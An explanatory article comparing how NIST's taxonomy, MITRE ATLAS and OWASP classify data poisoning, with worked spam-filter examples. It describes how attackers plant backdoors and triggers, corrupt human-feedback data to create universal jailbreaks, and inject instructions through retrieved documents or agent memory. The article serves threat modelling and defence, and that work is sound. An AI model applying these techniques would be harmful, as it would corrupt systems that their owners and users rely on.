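# How NIST, MITRE ATLAS and OWASP classify data poisoning

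## Data poisoning and the three kinds of framework that describe it

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine learning system through the data it learns from. The attacker adds, removes or changes some of that data so that the model behaves in a way its developer did not intend. The first known poisoning attack, in 2006, misled software that wrote signatures for detecting computer worms. An attack on spam filters followed in 2008, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US government's reference work on attacks of this type.

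Three widely cited public frameworks cover data poisoning, and they classify it differently. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, publishes the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of what attackers do to AI systems. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, issues a top-ten list of risks to applications that run on language models.

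### How corrupted data changes a model

A machine learning model gets its rules from examples, not from a programmer as a conventional program does. A training algorithm compares the model's outputs with the examples and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, to reduce the error. Anyone who can supply examples can therefore influence the rules.

Suppose a company trains a toy spam filter on 100 spam emails and 100 legitimate ones. The word "invoice" appears in 10 of the spam emails and 40 of the legitimate ones, so 20% of the emails with that word are spam. The filter blocks an email when this figure passes 50%, so it lets invoices through. An attacker then sends the company 50 junk emails that each contain the word "invoice". Staff mark them as spam, and the company retrains the filter on the original emails with the new ones added. The word now appears in 60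 spam emails and the same 40 legitimate ones, which raises the figure to 60%, and the filter starts blocking real invoices.

The staff correctly labelled the 50 messages as spam, and nobody at the company made a mistake. The attacker didn't need a password and only had to know that the filter would learn from incoming mail.

Real filters combine the evidence of many words, so the 2008 attack filled spam with long runs of words from ordinary mail. The filter then blocked so much legitimate mail that it was of little use. Vassilev and colleagues add that the attackers knew the learning algorithm and the training data, a much stronger position than most outsiders have. Poisoning a neural network works similarly, but the influence of a bad example is spread across the weights, so there is no table of word counts to inspect afterwards.

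### The main terms

*Availability poisoning* is meant to make a model perform badly overall, as in the 2008 attack. Vassilev and colleagues point out that developers can usually detect it because standard accuracy measures drop sharply.

*Targeted poisoning* is meant to change a model's output on a few chosen inputs, with no trigger added to them. Suppose a supplier's name appears in four legitimate messages and no spam. Adding twelve junk emails that mention the supplier raises the share of messages with its name that are spam from zero to 75% (12 of 16), and the filter starts to treat the name as a sign of spam. The filter's overall accuracy hardly changes, so a routine test would probably miss the poisoning.

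A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a chosen trigger. BadNets, a 2017 demonstration described by Vassilev and colleagues, added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a chosen class. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into that class. A spammer could try something similar with a meaningless string of letters. If enough training messages containing the string are labelled legitimate, a filter that weighs words together will treat the string as evidence that a message is legitimate, and the spammer can then add it to any message.

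*Model poisoning* means changing a model's behaviour by tampering with its weights or with the updates it receives in training. A crude example is editing the filter's stored word counts. In a subtler version, one device sends malicious updates during federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model and send their updates to a central server. The three frameworks differ on where data poisoning ends and model poisoning begins.

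*Supply-chain compromise* means attacking a victim through a dataset, model, package or tool that the victim takes from someone else. The term describes how an attack reaches the victim but not its effect, so it overlaps with the other terms. For example, a company that downloads a public collection of spam containing doctored messages has suffered both a supply-chain compromise and data poisoning.

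### Where data enters a language model system

A large language model (LLM) produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. A system built around an LLM takes in data at several points, and different people control the data at each point.

Pre-training comes first and uses by far the most data. The model learns general patterns from text, much of it from the open internet. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens for efficient training, which is more than any developer can read. Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content.

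In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a much smaller set of examples, often good answers to typical requests. Companies that adapt someone else's model also fine-tune it, using their own records. A small set is easier to check, but each example has more influence on the model.

To train a language model on human feedback, a developer has people compare alternative answers and pick the better one. The developer trains a reward model to predict those choices, then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A dishonest rater or a batch of forged comparisons corrupts the reward model, which then corrupts the language model.

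Many deployed systems use *retrieval-augmented generation (RAG)*, in which the language model answers from documents that the system retrieves for each question. An attacker who can edit those documents can insert false information. The attacker can also insert instructions, which the model may follow because it receives instructions and data through the same channel. Placing instructions in content that a language model will later read is called *indirect prompt injection*.

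The last entry point is an agent's memory. An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for instance by browsing the web or running commands, and reads the result of each step before taking the next. Some agents also save notes for later sessions, so a false note inserted by an attacker can still influence the agent days later.

Corrupted pre-training data, fine-tuning data or human feedback affects the model's weights, and the effects can persist in everything later built on the model. A planted document or note changes what the model reads but not its weights, and deleting it removes the source of the problem. On a strict definition, tampering with documents or memory is not data poisoning because no training takes place, though many practitioners call it that. The two kinds of attack also overlap in practice, because operators feed data from live use back into training. Vassilev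 and colleagues give the example of attack detectors in industrial plants. Operators often retrain these on recent sensor readings to keep up with gradual changes in the plant, and an attacker who fakes those readings can teach the detector to overlook a later attack.

### Who writes the frameworks, and for whom

NIST's document is a taxonomy, which sorts attacks into classes by stated criteria and fixes a name for each. A team from NIST, Northeastern University, Cisco, and the US and UK government institutes for AI safety and security wrote it, drawing on the research literature, conversations with specialists and their own research. It can therefore include attacks that no criminal has tried. The guidance is voluntary and is meant for people who design, develop, deploy, evaluate or govern AI systems. Hyrum Anderson, a co-author, told his employer, Cisco, that taxonomies organise what people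 know about attacks and make it easier to communicate in a fast-moving field.

When NIST released the current edition on March 24, 2025, it planned to update the report every year, but the actual pace has been slower. The previous edition is numbered 2023 but was published in 2024, and the next is still a draft, which NIST (2026) opened for comment on November 9, 2026. The draft focuses on attacks on agents and gives them their own index. It also uses "SI", for super intelligence, where earlier editions used "AI". The abstract is otherwise unchanged from 2025, so the new term does not indicate a narrower subject.

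ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) is organised around attackers' behaviour. MITRE (2023) describes it as a "living knowledge base" that draws on real attacks and on demonstrations by red teams, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of how intruders operate in ordinary computer networks. Both take the form of a matrix. Each column is a *tactic*, the attacker's aim at one step, and lists the *techniques* for achieving it. For example, reconnaissance is a tactic, and searching a company's published research for clues about its models is a technique. In MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the data file behind the ATLAS matrix, 14 of the 16 tactics link to a counterpart in ATT&CK.

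MITRE intends ATLAS to help security analysts and AI developers assess threats, plan red-team exercises and report attacks. People outside MITRE write part of it. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) thank 16 organisations, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase and Siemens, for contributions to the latest phase of work. They also report a move to monthly releases. Updates were previously irregular. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 18 between June 2021 and October 2025, with one gap of seven months. ATT&CK is also starting to cover AI, and its October 2026 version has its own AI-focused techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

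OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications is an awareness list that ranks ten risks and suggests what to do about each. OWASP (2026) credits hundreds of specialists with the current edition and addresses it to developers, software architects, security teams and the executives in charge of them. This edition is the third, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), and the versions have appeared at irregular intervals.

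Earlier rankings rested on practitioners' judgement alone. ReversingLabs (2026) reports that for the 2026 list, the project gathered records of 7,714 incidents, found 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify, and compared the practitioners' vote with the result. Judgement still has a large influence, since prompt injection ranks first but would not make the top ten on incident numbers alone. OWASP attributes this to teams working hard to stop it, so that fewer successful attacks reach the public databases. That may well be right, but it means that a risk's position on the list does not show how often it occurs.

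The editions to cite at the start of December 2026 are these:

| Framework | Edition | Date | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, *Adversarial Machine Learning* | AI 100-2e2025 (final) | March 2025 | Yearly by plan, slower in practice |
| NIST, same title | SP 2400-102e2026 (initial public draft) | November 9, 2026 | Comments close December 18, 2026 |
| MITRE ATLAS | Release 2026.07 | July 2026 | Monthly, so later releases may exist |
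| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | 2026 | August 3, 2026 | Irregular; third version |

### Different questions, different answers

Security teams use all three documents to build a *threat model*, a structured account of who might attack a system, by what routes and to what effect, and what defences the system has. Each document helps with a different part of it, as the poisoned spam filter shows. An analyst using NIST's taxonomy identifies the attacker's aim, which was to make the filter useless, and what the attacker controlled, which was a share of its training data. An analyst using ATLAS reconstructs the sequence of steps: the attacker found out that the filter learns from incoming mail, composed the messages, sent them and waited for the retraining. OWASP's list does not apply, because a filter that counts words is not a language model application. If the company replaced the filter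 with one built on a language model, the list would help the team decide how much of its budget poisoning deserves compared with nine other risks.

These answers differ but do not contradict one another, and many apparent conflicts between the frameworks are similar. For example, the number of entries is a poor basis for comparison because NIST lists an attack under several headings when it can serve several goals. A low rank from OWASP is also consistent with a full treatment from NIST, which does not rank attacks by urgency.

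Other differences are substantive. If one framework counts a doctored document in a retrieval system as data poisoning and another counts it as prompt injection, a team may pick the wrong defence, because screening the training data won't catch a document the system fetches a year later. A fair test of whether a difference is substantive is to use both frameworks to answer the same question about the same attack and see whether the answers still differ.

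A *crosswalk*, a table that matches the categories of one framework to those of another, can hide such a divergence, because two labels may share a row and still cover different attacks. OWASP includes such mappings in an appendix to the 2026 list and announced a separate crosswalk in September 2026. Cyber Security News names two NIST documents in the appendix, the agency's general framework for managing AI risk and its companion profile for generative AI, but does not name NIST's taxonomy of attacks.

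## How NIST sorts poisoning by the attacker's goal and means

In the 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks along five dimensions: the type of AI system, the stage of its life when the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They define poisoning broadly by its stage, as any attack during training. The other four dimensions distinguish one poisoning attack from another.

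### The five dimensions

*Predictive AI*, such as a spam filter or a house-price model, sorts inputs into categories or estimates numbers. *Generative AI* produces new content, such as text or images. NIST has a separate taxonomy for each, but a system's type depends partly on its use, because a language model can also do predictive work, such as judging whether a review is positive.

The attack stage is either training or deployment, when people use the finished model. Vassilev and colleagues consider data poisoning possible under every method of learning, including those that use no labels. Model poisoning is most common in federated learning and in supply chains.

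Three of the attacker's goals come from traditional computer security. In an *availability breakdown*, other users lose timely and reliable access to the system's services. In an *integrity violation*, the system produces outputs that suit the attacker. In a *privacy compromise*, it leaks restricted information, such as its training data. Generative AI adds a fourth goal, *misuse enablement*, in which the attacker bypasses technical restrictions imposed by the system's owner.

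The definition of availability must be read loosely to cover poisoning, because a poisoned spam filter still runs and answers on time. Vassilev and colleagues count the attack as an availability breakdown because the degraded filter is in effect unusable. That reasoning is weaker for another example they discuss under availability poisoning, an industrial attack detector that learns from faked sensor readings. The detector keeps working but misses the attacks the attacker wants it to miss, which looks more like an integrity violation by their own definitions.

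The attacker's knowledge ranges from *white-box*, where they know the training data and the model's design and settings, to *black-box*, where they know little or nothing and can at most send queries. *Grey-box* covers everything in between, such as knowing the design but not the weights. Researchers study white-box attackers mainly to see how a system holds up in the worst case.

### What a poisoner controls

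The taxonomy for predictive AI has six attacker capabilities, and five of them matter for poisoning:

| Capability | What it means | Where it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | The attacker can insert or modify some training examples | Availability, targeted and backdoor poisoning |
| Label limit | The attacker cannot choose the labels of those examples | Clean-label variants |
| Testing data control | The attacker can alter inputs to the finished model | Backdoor poisoning, to present the trigger |
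| Model control | The attacker can change the weights or send malicious updates | Model poisoning |
| Source code control | The attacker can change the training algorithm or its software libraries | Some backdoors and supply-chain model poisoning |

The remaining capability, query access, lets an attacker send inputs to a finished model and read the outputs. It matters mostly for attacks on deployed systems.

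Label limit is an odd entry because it restricts the attacker. Poisoning under this restriction is called *clean-label*. Vassilev and colleagues regard it as realistic, since many organisations collect data from outside and label it themselves. For instance, anyone can submit a file to a platform that collects malware samples, but antivirus signatures or other outside methods then determine its label. The attack on the toy spam filter was also clean-label, because the company's staff correctly labelled the attacker's emails.

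### Availability poisoning

The simplest way to degrade a model's overall performance is *label flipping*, in which the attacker supplies training examples with wrong labels. The attacker needs no knowledge of the model but may have to corrupt a large share of the data.

The 2006 attack on worm detection targeted Polygraph, which generated signatures from features that stay the same across copies of a worm. Perdisci and colleagues created suspicious network traffic containing fake features of this kind, which misled the algorithm about what to look for.

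A clean-label attacker can alter training examples but not their labels. Vassilev and colleagues cite one method in which the attacker trains a generative model to produce noise, then adds the noise to training examples so that the resulting classifier performs as badly as possible. Because the labels stay correct, checking them would not reveal the attack. Availability poisoning can also work where there are no labels, for example against software that groups malware by its behaviour.

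### Choosing the most damaging examples

An attacker can also calculate which examples would do the most harm. The difficulty is that the effect of a poisoned example depends on the model that results from training on it. The attacker therefore has to solve one optimisation problem, the choice of examples, with another inside it, the victim's training. Mathematicians call this *bilevel optimisation*. Vassilev and colleagues describe the problem in words. In symbols, it takes this general form:

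> Choose P to maximise A(V, ŵ(P)),
>
> where ŵ(P) = arg min over w of L(D ∪ P, w).

The second line describes the victim's training:

- D is the clean training data, and P is the set of poisoned examples. The attacker must choose P within limits, such as a maximum number of examples or a range of plausible values.
- D ∪ P is the two sets combined.
- w stands for the model's weights, and L is the training loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce.
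- "arg min over w" means the value of w that makes L smallest, so ŵ(P) is the model that the victim ends up with after training on the poisoned data.

The first line describes the attacker's aim. V is a set of test examples, and A measures how badly the trained model does on them. For a regression model, which estimates numbers, A can be the mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between estimates and true values. For a support vector machine, which draws a boundary between two classes, A can be the hinge loss. This is zero for examples safely on the correct side of the boundary and grows as they move towards and past it.

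Suppose a shop estimates delivery time as a single number w, the average of its past records, because the average gives the smallest squared error on them. The shop has nine records of 10 days each, and an attacker can add one record, p, of between 0 and 60 days. After training, the estimate is (90 + p) / 10. If V is one ordinary delivery of 10 days, a fake record of 0 days gives an estimate of 9 and a squared error of 1. A fake record of 60 days gives an estimate of 15 and a squared error of 25, the highest the attacker can reach. If the shop rejected records above 20 days, the maximum squared error would fall to 1.

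Here a simple formula solves the inner problem. For a neural network, solving it in full would require a new training run for every candidate P, so attackers approximate the solution. Vassilev and colleagues say that these attacks may need white-box access to the model and the training data. A grey-box attacker can instead build a substitute model, work out poisoned examples for it and use them against the real target. Examples made for one model often also work against others, a property called *transferability*.

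The same formula can describe targeted poisoning if V is the chosen input and A measures how strongly the model gives the wrong answer the attacker wants. For a backdoor, V consists of inputs with the trigger added.

### Targeted poisoning

An attacker who controls the labels can change the output on a few chosen inputs by inserting several examples with the desired wrong label. Because this is easy, researchers have concentrated on clean-label attacks, in which the attacker doesn't control the labels.

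Shafahi and colleagues developed a poisoning attack based on *feature collision*. A neural network converts an image into a list of numbers, called features, before it picks a class. Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to label a certain photo of a dog as a cat. The attacker slightly adjusts the pixels of a cat picture until its features nearly match those of the dog photo. People still see a cat and label it as one. Training on this picture teaches the network to associate those features with cats, which can lead it to label the dog photo as a cat.

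According to Vassilev and colleagues, researchers had tested nearly all of these attacks only on images, where an attacker can make tiny changes to pixels. The exception, StingRay, requires the attacker to control a large fraction of the training set.

Jagielski and colleagues widened the target to a *subpopulation*, such as all inputs that share certain features. The attacker needs to know little about the model, and the number of poisoned examples required is proportional to the size of the group. The toy attack that made the filter more likely to flag any email naming a particular supplier is a subpopulation attack. Vassilev and colleagues treat subpopulation attacks as targeted poisoning but set no upper limit on the size of the group. An attack on a group containing half of all inputs would be hard to tell from availability poisoning.

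### Backdoor poisoning

Vassilev and colleagues write that backdoor poisoning is the only attack in the literature that requires control of both training and testing data. The attacker plants a trigger in the training data and then presents it in the testing data. In targeted poisoning, the attacker can leave the chosen input unchanged.

Researchers have varied the backdoor attack since BadNets, which used a small patch as the trigger. Some moved the trigger around the image so that the model learned to respond to it anywhere. Wenger and colleagues used physical objects, including sunglasses and earrings, to backdoor facial recognition systems. Others designed *latent* backdoors, which survive when a later user fine-tunes the last few layers of the network on clean data.

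Unlike BadNets, a *clean-label backdoor* doesn't require the attacker to change labels, though it typically takes more poisoned examples. Severi and colleagues used this kind of attack against malware classifiers, choosing small triggers with techniques meant to explain a model's decisions. The attacker plants the trigger in harmless programs and submits them to a source of training data. The programs are correctly labeled harmless, and the classifier learns to treat the trigger as a sign that a program is safe. The attacker can then add the trigger to real malware. Severi and colleagues showed that the attack worked on several types of model, with datasets of Windows programs, PDF files and Android apps.

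An attacker can also create a backdoor without changing the training data. A company that outsources training gives the contractor control of the training code, and a dishonest contractor can build the backdoor into that code or into the structure of the network.

### Model poisoning

Only availability, targeted and backdoor poisoning are sorted by the attacker's objective, although Vassilev and colleagues present all four poisoning classes that way. The fourth, model poisoning, is a means. The attacker tampers with the model itself, which can produce any of the other three effects. Model poisoning has no clean-label variant, because the attacker doesn't depend on the victim's labels.

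TrojNN attacks conventionally trained networks, starting from a finished model. The attacker works backwards from the model to find a suitable trigger, then retrains it on outside data containing that trigger. The attack uses poisoned data, but the attacker does the training.

Most research on model poisoning concerns federated learning. Suppose a server averages the updates from ten devices, and nine honest devices send an update of 0 for a certain weight. An attacker on the tenth can raise the weight by 1 by sending an update of 10. Vassilev and colleagues call this *model boosting*. It lets one device plant a targeted error or a backdoor, whereas ruining the whole model usually requires control of a large percentage of the devices. Most of these backdoors fade if the attacker's devices stop taking part regularly, but backdoors in weights that the model rarely uses last longer.

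Model poisoning can also come from a supplier. Many developers train networks with *dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of the network at each step so that it does not rely too heavily on any of them. In the Dropout Attack, someone who controls the source of randomness manipulates which parts are switched off, and the finished model does worse on categories the attacker selected. The training data are clean and the attacker never edits a weight directly, so this case fits the definition of model poisoning as an attack on the model's parameters only loosely.

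### Why poisoning of generative AI sits under supply-chain attacks

Vassilev and colleagues cover poisoning of predictive AI in its own section but discuss poisoning of generative AI under supply-chain attacks, mainly because several organisations often share the work on a generative system. Developers of large models scrape data from many sources, and other companies then build products on those models. An attacker can exploit this by publishing a model that already contains a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which such backdoors survived both fine-tuning and additional safety training.

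Their examples of data poisoning go beyond scraped web pages. An attacker who corrupts human feedback can plant a phrase that works as a universal *jailbreak*, which gets the model past its restrictions on any request. Poisoned training data can also lead a coding assistant to suggest insecure code, and poisoned instruction data can make a model give useless answers to queries containing a certain word or phrase. Vassilev and colleagues call this phrase a trigger but classify the attack as targeted poisoning. That makes sense if ordinary users type the phrase on their own, but if the attacker has to insert it, the attack meets their definition of a backdoor.

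The supply-chain heading suits scraped data and downloaded models, but not an employee who tampers with the company's own fine-tuning data, or the users of a chatbot that learns from its conversations, as Microsoft's Tay did in 2016. Counting those users as suppliers of data would make almost every poisoning attack a supply-chain attack, and the heading would no longer help to tell attacks apart.

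The reasons for the supply-chain heading also apply to predictive AI. Suppose an attacker buys an expired web domain that hosts pictures for a public dataset. One company uses the dataset to train an image classifier, and another uses it to train an image generator. NIST's taxonomy puts the attack on the classifier under poisoning and the attack on the generator under supply-chain attacks, even though the attacker did the same thing to both.

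Cisco's account of the 2025 edition, written by two of its co-authors, explains that the taxonomy's diagrams omit supply-chain attacks because such attacks are not a violation specific to a model. This is a good reason to record the supply chain separately, as the route an attack takes. The supply-chain heading is useful as a warning about where large models are most exposed. For classification, the capability that matters is control of training data, however the attacker obtained it.

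### The numbered identifiers

The 2025 edition opens with an index that gives attacks identifiers, such as NISTAML.024 for targeted poisoning. The first two digits indicate the group: 01 for availability, 02 for integrity, 03 for privacy, 04 for misuse and 05 for the supply chain. A third digit indicates the attack. According to Vassilev's conference slides, *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy* (2025), the index allows precise references to attacks and defences and should help companies build products that check compliance.

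These are the index entries for poisoning:

| Entry | Identifier | Group in predictive AI | Group in generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | .013 | Availability | Availability, integrity |
| Clean-label poisoning | .012 | Availability, integrity | None |
| Clean-label backdoor | .021 | Integrity | None |
| Backdoor poisoning | .023 | Integrity | Integrity, privacy |
| Targeted poisoning | .024 | Integrity | Integrity |
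| Model poisoning | .011 | Availability | None |
| Model poisoning | .026 | Integrity | None |
| Model poisoning | .051 | Supply chain | Supply chain |

Data poisoning, clean-label poisoning, backdoor poisoning and model poisoning each appear under more than one group because each can serve different goals. The name of the technique is therefore often not enough to identify the attacker's goal, and an analyst has to establish it from the facts of the case.

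NIST handles this overlap inconsistently in its numbering. Clean-label poisoning has an availability number even when the attacker's goal is an integrity violation. The number for model poisoning depends on the goal, and there is a third number for attacks through a supplier. A model that a supplier has poisoned to misclassify certain inputs could reasonably be classified as .026 or .051. A security team that counts incidents by identifier should record the goal and the route separately, or its totals will be misleading.

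The index also differs from the text in several places:

- Data poisoning does not appear in the supply-chain group, although the section on generative AI treats it as a supply-chain attack.
- Prompt injection is the only entry under misuse, but a poisoned phrase that works as a universal jailbreak serves the same goal.
- In predictive AI, no poisoning appears under privacy. Yet the text cites research in which poisoning helped an attacker infer facts about a training set, such as the share of records with a sensitive attribute.
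- "Training data attacks" (.037) appears under privacy, but the matching paragraph is a general description of data and model poisoning.

Some of these look like editing slips. Since June 3, 2025, NIST's web page for the report by Vassilev and colleagues has carried a notice of an error on the first page of the index, which NIST plans to correct in a future revision. That page contains all the identifiers for predictive AI, so anyone building a tool on them should check the notice first.

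### From the 2024 edition to the 2026 draft

NIST published a draft of the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues on March 8, 2023, and the first final edition on January 4, 2024. The four classes of predictive poisoning were already in place, and much of the text about them is the same in the 2025 edition. The 2024 edition has no index, so references to it cannot use identifiers.

The treatment of generative AI changed more. In 2024, Vassilev and colleagues began their supply-chain section with unsafe file formats, which can let a downloaded model run hidden code when someone opens it. They then covered poisoning in one short passage. In 2025, they dropped the file formats, leaving most ordinary software flaws to other security guides, and covered data poisoning and model poisoning separately. They also added attacks on fine-tuning and human feedback, and replaced source code control with model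 control in the list of attacker capabilities.

The fourth goal became narrower in the 2025 edition. The 2024 edition called it "abuse" and included any repurposing of a system for harmful ends, such as producing hate speech. The 2025 edition calls it "misuse enablement" and requires the attacker to deliberately get around a technical restriction. Using an unrestricted model to write propaganda could therefore count under the old definition but not the new one.

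The two editions also give different impressions of the danger. In 2024, Vassilev and colleagues cited a Microsoft report that poisoning was considered the most critical vulnerability of machine learning systems in use. They also cited research in which poisoning 0.001% of a large, unfiltered web dataset was enough to cause targeted failures. A new passage on real incidents in the 2025 edition describes poisoning as difficult because the attacker needs some control over training. The 2025 edition leaves out the Microsoft finding and says only that an attacker may need "a relatively small portion" of the data. The authors may not have changed their minds, since Vassilev repeated the 0.001% figure in the 2025 slides and called large-scale poisoning feasible. Anyone who cites NIST on the seriousness of poisoning should name the edition.

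The first two final editions came out almost 15 months apart. The next edition is still a draft at the start of December 2026, more than 20 months after the second, so the March 2025 identifiers remain the ones to cite.

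## How MITRE ATLAS divides poisoning into steps of an attack

NIST classifies poisoning attacks by what the attacker wants and controls. ATLAS instead divides an attack into steps and has a separate entry for each, so one attack usually has several ATLAS identifiers. An analyst might use one entry to record that an attacker published a doctored dataset, another to record that it reached the victim's company, and a third to record its effect on the company's model.

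### Tactics, techniques and sub-techniques

MITRE arranges the 16 columns of the ATLAS matrix roughly in the order of an intrusion, from reconnaissance to impact, but an attacker can skip columns or return to earlier ones. Six tactics matter most for poisoning:

| Column | Tactic | What the attacker is trying to do |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Resource Development | Make, buy or steal what the attack will need |
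| 3 | Initial Access | Get into the AI system |
| 4 | AI Model Access | Reach the model, for example by using a product that contains it |
| 6 | Persistence | Keep a foothold despite restarts and changed passwords |
| 13 | AI Attack Staging | Tailor the attack to the target model |
| 16 | Impact | Manipulate, disrupt, discredit or destroy the system or its data |

AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging are the two tactics with no counterpart in ATT&CK.

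Every identifier starts with "AML", followed by "TA" and a number for tactics or "T" and a number for techniques. Some techniques have narrower versions called *sub-techniques*, whose identifiers add three digits. For example, AI Supply Chain Compromise (AML.T0010) has six sub-techniques, covering hardware, AI software, data, models, stores of packaged software, and tools for agents. The one for data is AML.T0010.002.

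A technique can serve several tactics. Evade AI Model (AML.T0015), which means getting a model to misidentify an input, appears under three. Fooling a face scanner can get an attacker into a system (Initial Access), fooling a malware detector keeps the attacker hidden (Defense Evasion), and sometimes the wrong answer is itself the harm (Impact). The technique keeps the same identifier under all three tactics, whereas NIST gives model poisoning different identifiers depending on the attacker's goal or route.

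### Platform labels and maturity grades

Each technique has one or more of four platform labels. Predictive AI, Generative AI and Agentic AI indicate the kind of AI system under attack. Enterprise marks steps that involve ordinary computer systems and accounts, such as logging in with a stolen password.

ATLAS gives Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020) all three of its AI labels, so it avoids NIST's split between predictive and generative AI. It uses the same two entries for a poisoned dataset, one for the poisoning and one for the route, whichever kind of model the dataset corrupts.

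Each technique also has a *maturity grade*, which indicates the strongest kind of evidence that it works. MITRE added the grades in September 2025 and defines them as follows:

- **Feasible:** the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- **Realized:** a real attacker has used it in an actual incident.

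The ATLAS website now has a filter for these grades, which Cunningham and Dotter recommend for telling emerging threats from mature ones. The filter is useful for that, but the grades don't measure how often an attack happens or how much damage it does, and an attack needs only one incident to be graded "realized".

The grades can also be out of date. MITRE grades deepfake-assisted phishing, in which criminals imitate someone's voice or face, as only "feasible". Yet the same entry describes extensive criminal campaigns and cites a reported loss of $25 million at the engineering firm Arup. By MITRE's definitions, the grade should be "realized". So a low grade is weak evidence that nobody has used a technique.

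### A poisoned dataset's route through the matrix

Suppose a spammer wants a company's spam filter to accept any email that contains a certain meaningless string. The company has mentioned on its technical blog that it trains the filter on a public collection of labelled emails.

The spammer copies the collection and adds several hundred messages that contain the string and are labeled "legitimate". The spammer then opens an account on a dataset-sharing site and uploads the result as an updated edition. ATLAS classifies opening the account as Establish Accounts (AML.T0021) and the upload as the "Datasets" version of Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts (AML.T0115.000). Both belong to Resource Development.

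MITRE's definition of AML.T0115.000 covers new datasets as well as altered copies of legitimate ones. The attacker may have manipulated the samples, labels, other annotations or metadata. They may distribute the dataset through repositories, file-sharing services or a compromised data source. The entry applies even if nobody downloads the dataset. At this stage the company has not been harmed and cannot see the attack in its own logs.

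An engineer at the company then downloads the "updated" collection. This is AML.T0010.002, the supply-chain entry for data. ATLAS lists it under Initial Access, although only the spammer's data has entered the company's network and the spammer still has no account there. MITRE notes that some supply-chain attacks also need a secondary form of access to succeed. Here the spammer needs to be able to send emails to the filter, which anyone can do.

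AML.T0010.002 can apply even when no poisoning took place, because the data may contain conventional malware instead. The entry also covers private datasets that the attacker never published or hosted, because companies often hire outside firms to label their data, and an attacker can change the labels at those firms.

When the company trains its filter on the collection, the attack reaches the step that ATLAS lists under Persistence as Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020). The spammer does nothing at this step, because the company's training run creates the backdoor. Weeks or months may have passed since the upload, so an incident report should date the upload, the download and the training separately.

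The spammer can now send a test message to see whether the string works, a step ATLAS lists as Verify Attack (AML.T0042) under AI Attack Staging. In the last step, Evade AI Model, the spammer adds the string to real spam, and the filter lets it through.

These are the main poisoning entries, including one for attacks on the dataset itself:

| Step | Entry | Tactic | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the doctored dataset | AML.T0115.000 | Resource Development | Demonstrated |
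| Reach the victim through its data supply | AML.T0010.002 | Initial Access | Realized |
| Corrupt what the model learns | AML.T0020 | Persistence | Realized |
| Spoil the dataset itself | AML.T0059 | Impact | Demonstrated |

MITRE grades each step separately, so two "realized" entries do not show that anyone has carried out the whole sequence. The grade for publishing a poisoned dataset implies that MITRE knows of no real attacker who has done so. The "realized" grade for AML.T0010.002 is presumably based on other kinds of incidents, such as malware hidden in data or tampering with a source the victim already used.

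MITRE records actual operations as case studies, in the same step-by-step form. PromptRiskDB, a website that reproduces ATLAS entries, has a copy of one called *Web-Scale Data Poisoning*. In this case, researchers from Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich, NVIDIA and elsewhere found expired domains that an attacker could buy in datasets made up of lists of web addresses. The record divides their work into six steps, with Resource Development and Impact among the tactics, and classes the case as an exercise because researchers carried it out.

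### Why poisoning counts as persistence

In network security, an attacker achieves persistence by leaving behind something that survives a restart or a password change, such as a hidden program. MITRE extends the idea to AI, where it says attackers typically leave behind poisoned training data or manipulated models.

Even if the company changed every password, reinstalled its servers and deleted the downloaded collection, the spam filter would still accept the string, because the association is now in its weights. MITRE notes in its definition of AML.T0020 that the behaviour may remain in the model after the poisoned data is gone.

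Poisoned data can also outlast the model. If the company trains a new filter from scratch on the same collection, the new filter will learn the same backdoor. To clean up properly, the company therefore has to remove the doctored messages and replace the model that learned from them.

Persistence suits backdoors best, because the spammer can come back and use the string at any time. An attack that makes the filter block one supplier's emails also causes a lasting error, but it doesn't give the attacker a way back in. Availability poisoning may not last, since staff will probably notice a useless filter and replace it. Both of these attacks are meant to do damage, which is closer to MITRE's description of Impact.

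MITRE could have listed AML.T0020 under both tactics, as it does with other techniques, but chose Persistence alone. The label "Persistence" in an incident report therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the attacker can return. The same is true of the separate entries for tampering with retrieved documents, an agent's memory and its tools, which MITRE also lists under Persistence.

### When the dataset itself is the target

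Some attackers may only want to ruin a dataset. Erode Dataset Integrity (AML.T0059), under Impact, covers manipulation that makes a dataset less useful, reduces trust in it or makes its users waste resources correcting it. The definition does not mention training or a model's behaviour.

Suppose a vandal scrambles a tenth of the labels in a shared collection of medical images. The maintainers notice before anyone uses the collection and spend two months checking every label. The attack has succeeded even though no model was trained on the scrambled labels. This case fits AML.T0059 but not AML.T0020, which covers attempts to influence a model. If a hospital had already trained a model on the scrambled labels, an analyst could reasonably record both.

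The vandal's attack doesn't clearly fit NIST's taxonomy, which limits poisoning to attacks during training. It is data poisoning in the strict sense only if the vandal meant to change how a model behaves, even though MITRE uses the verb "poison" in its definition of AML.T0059.

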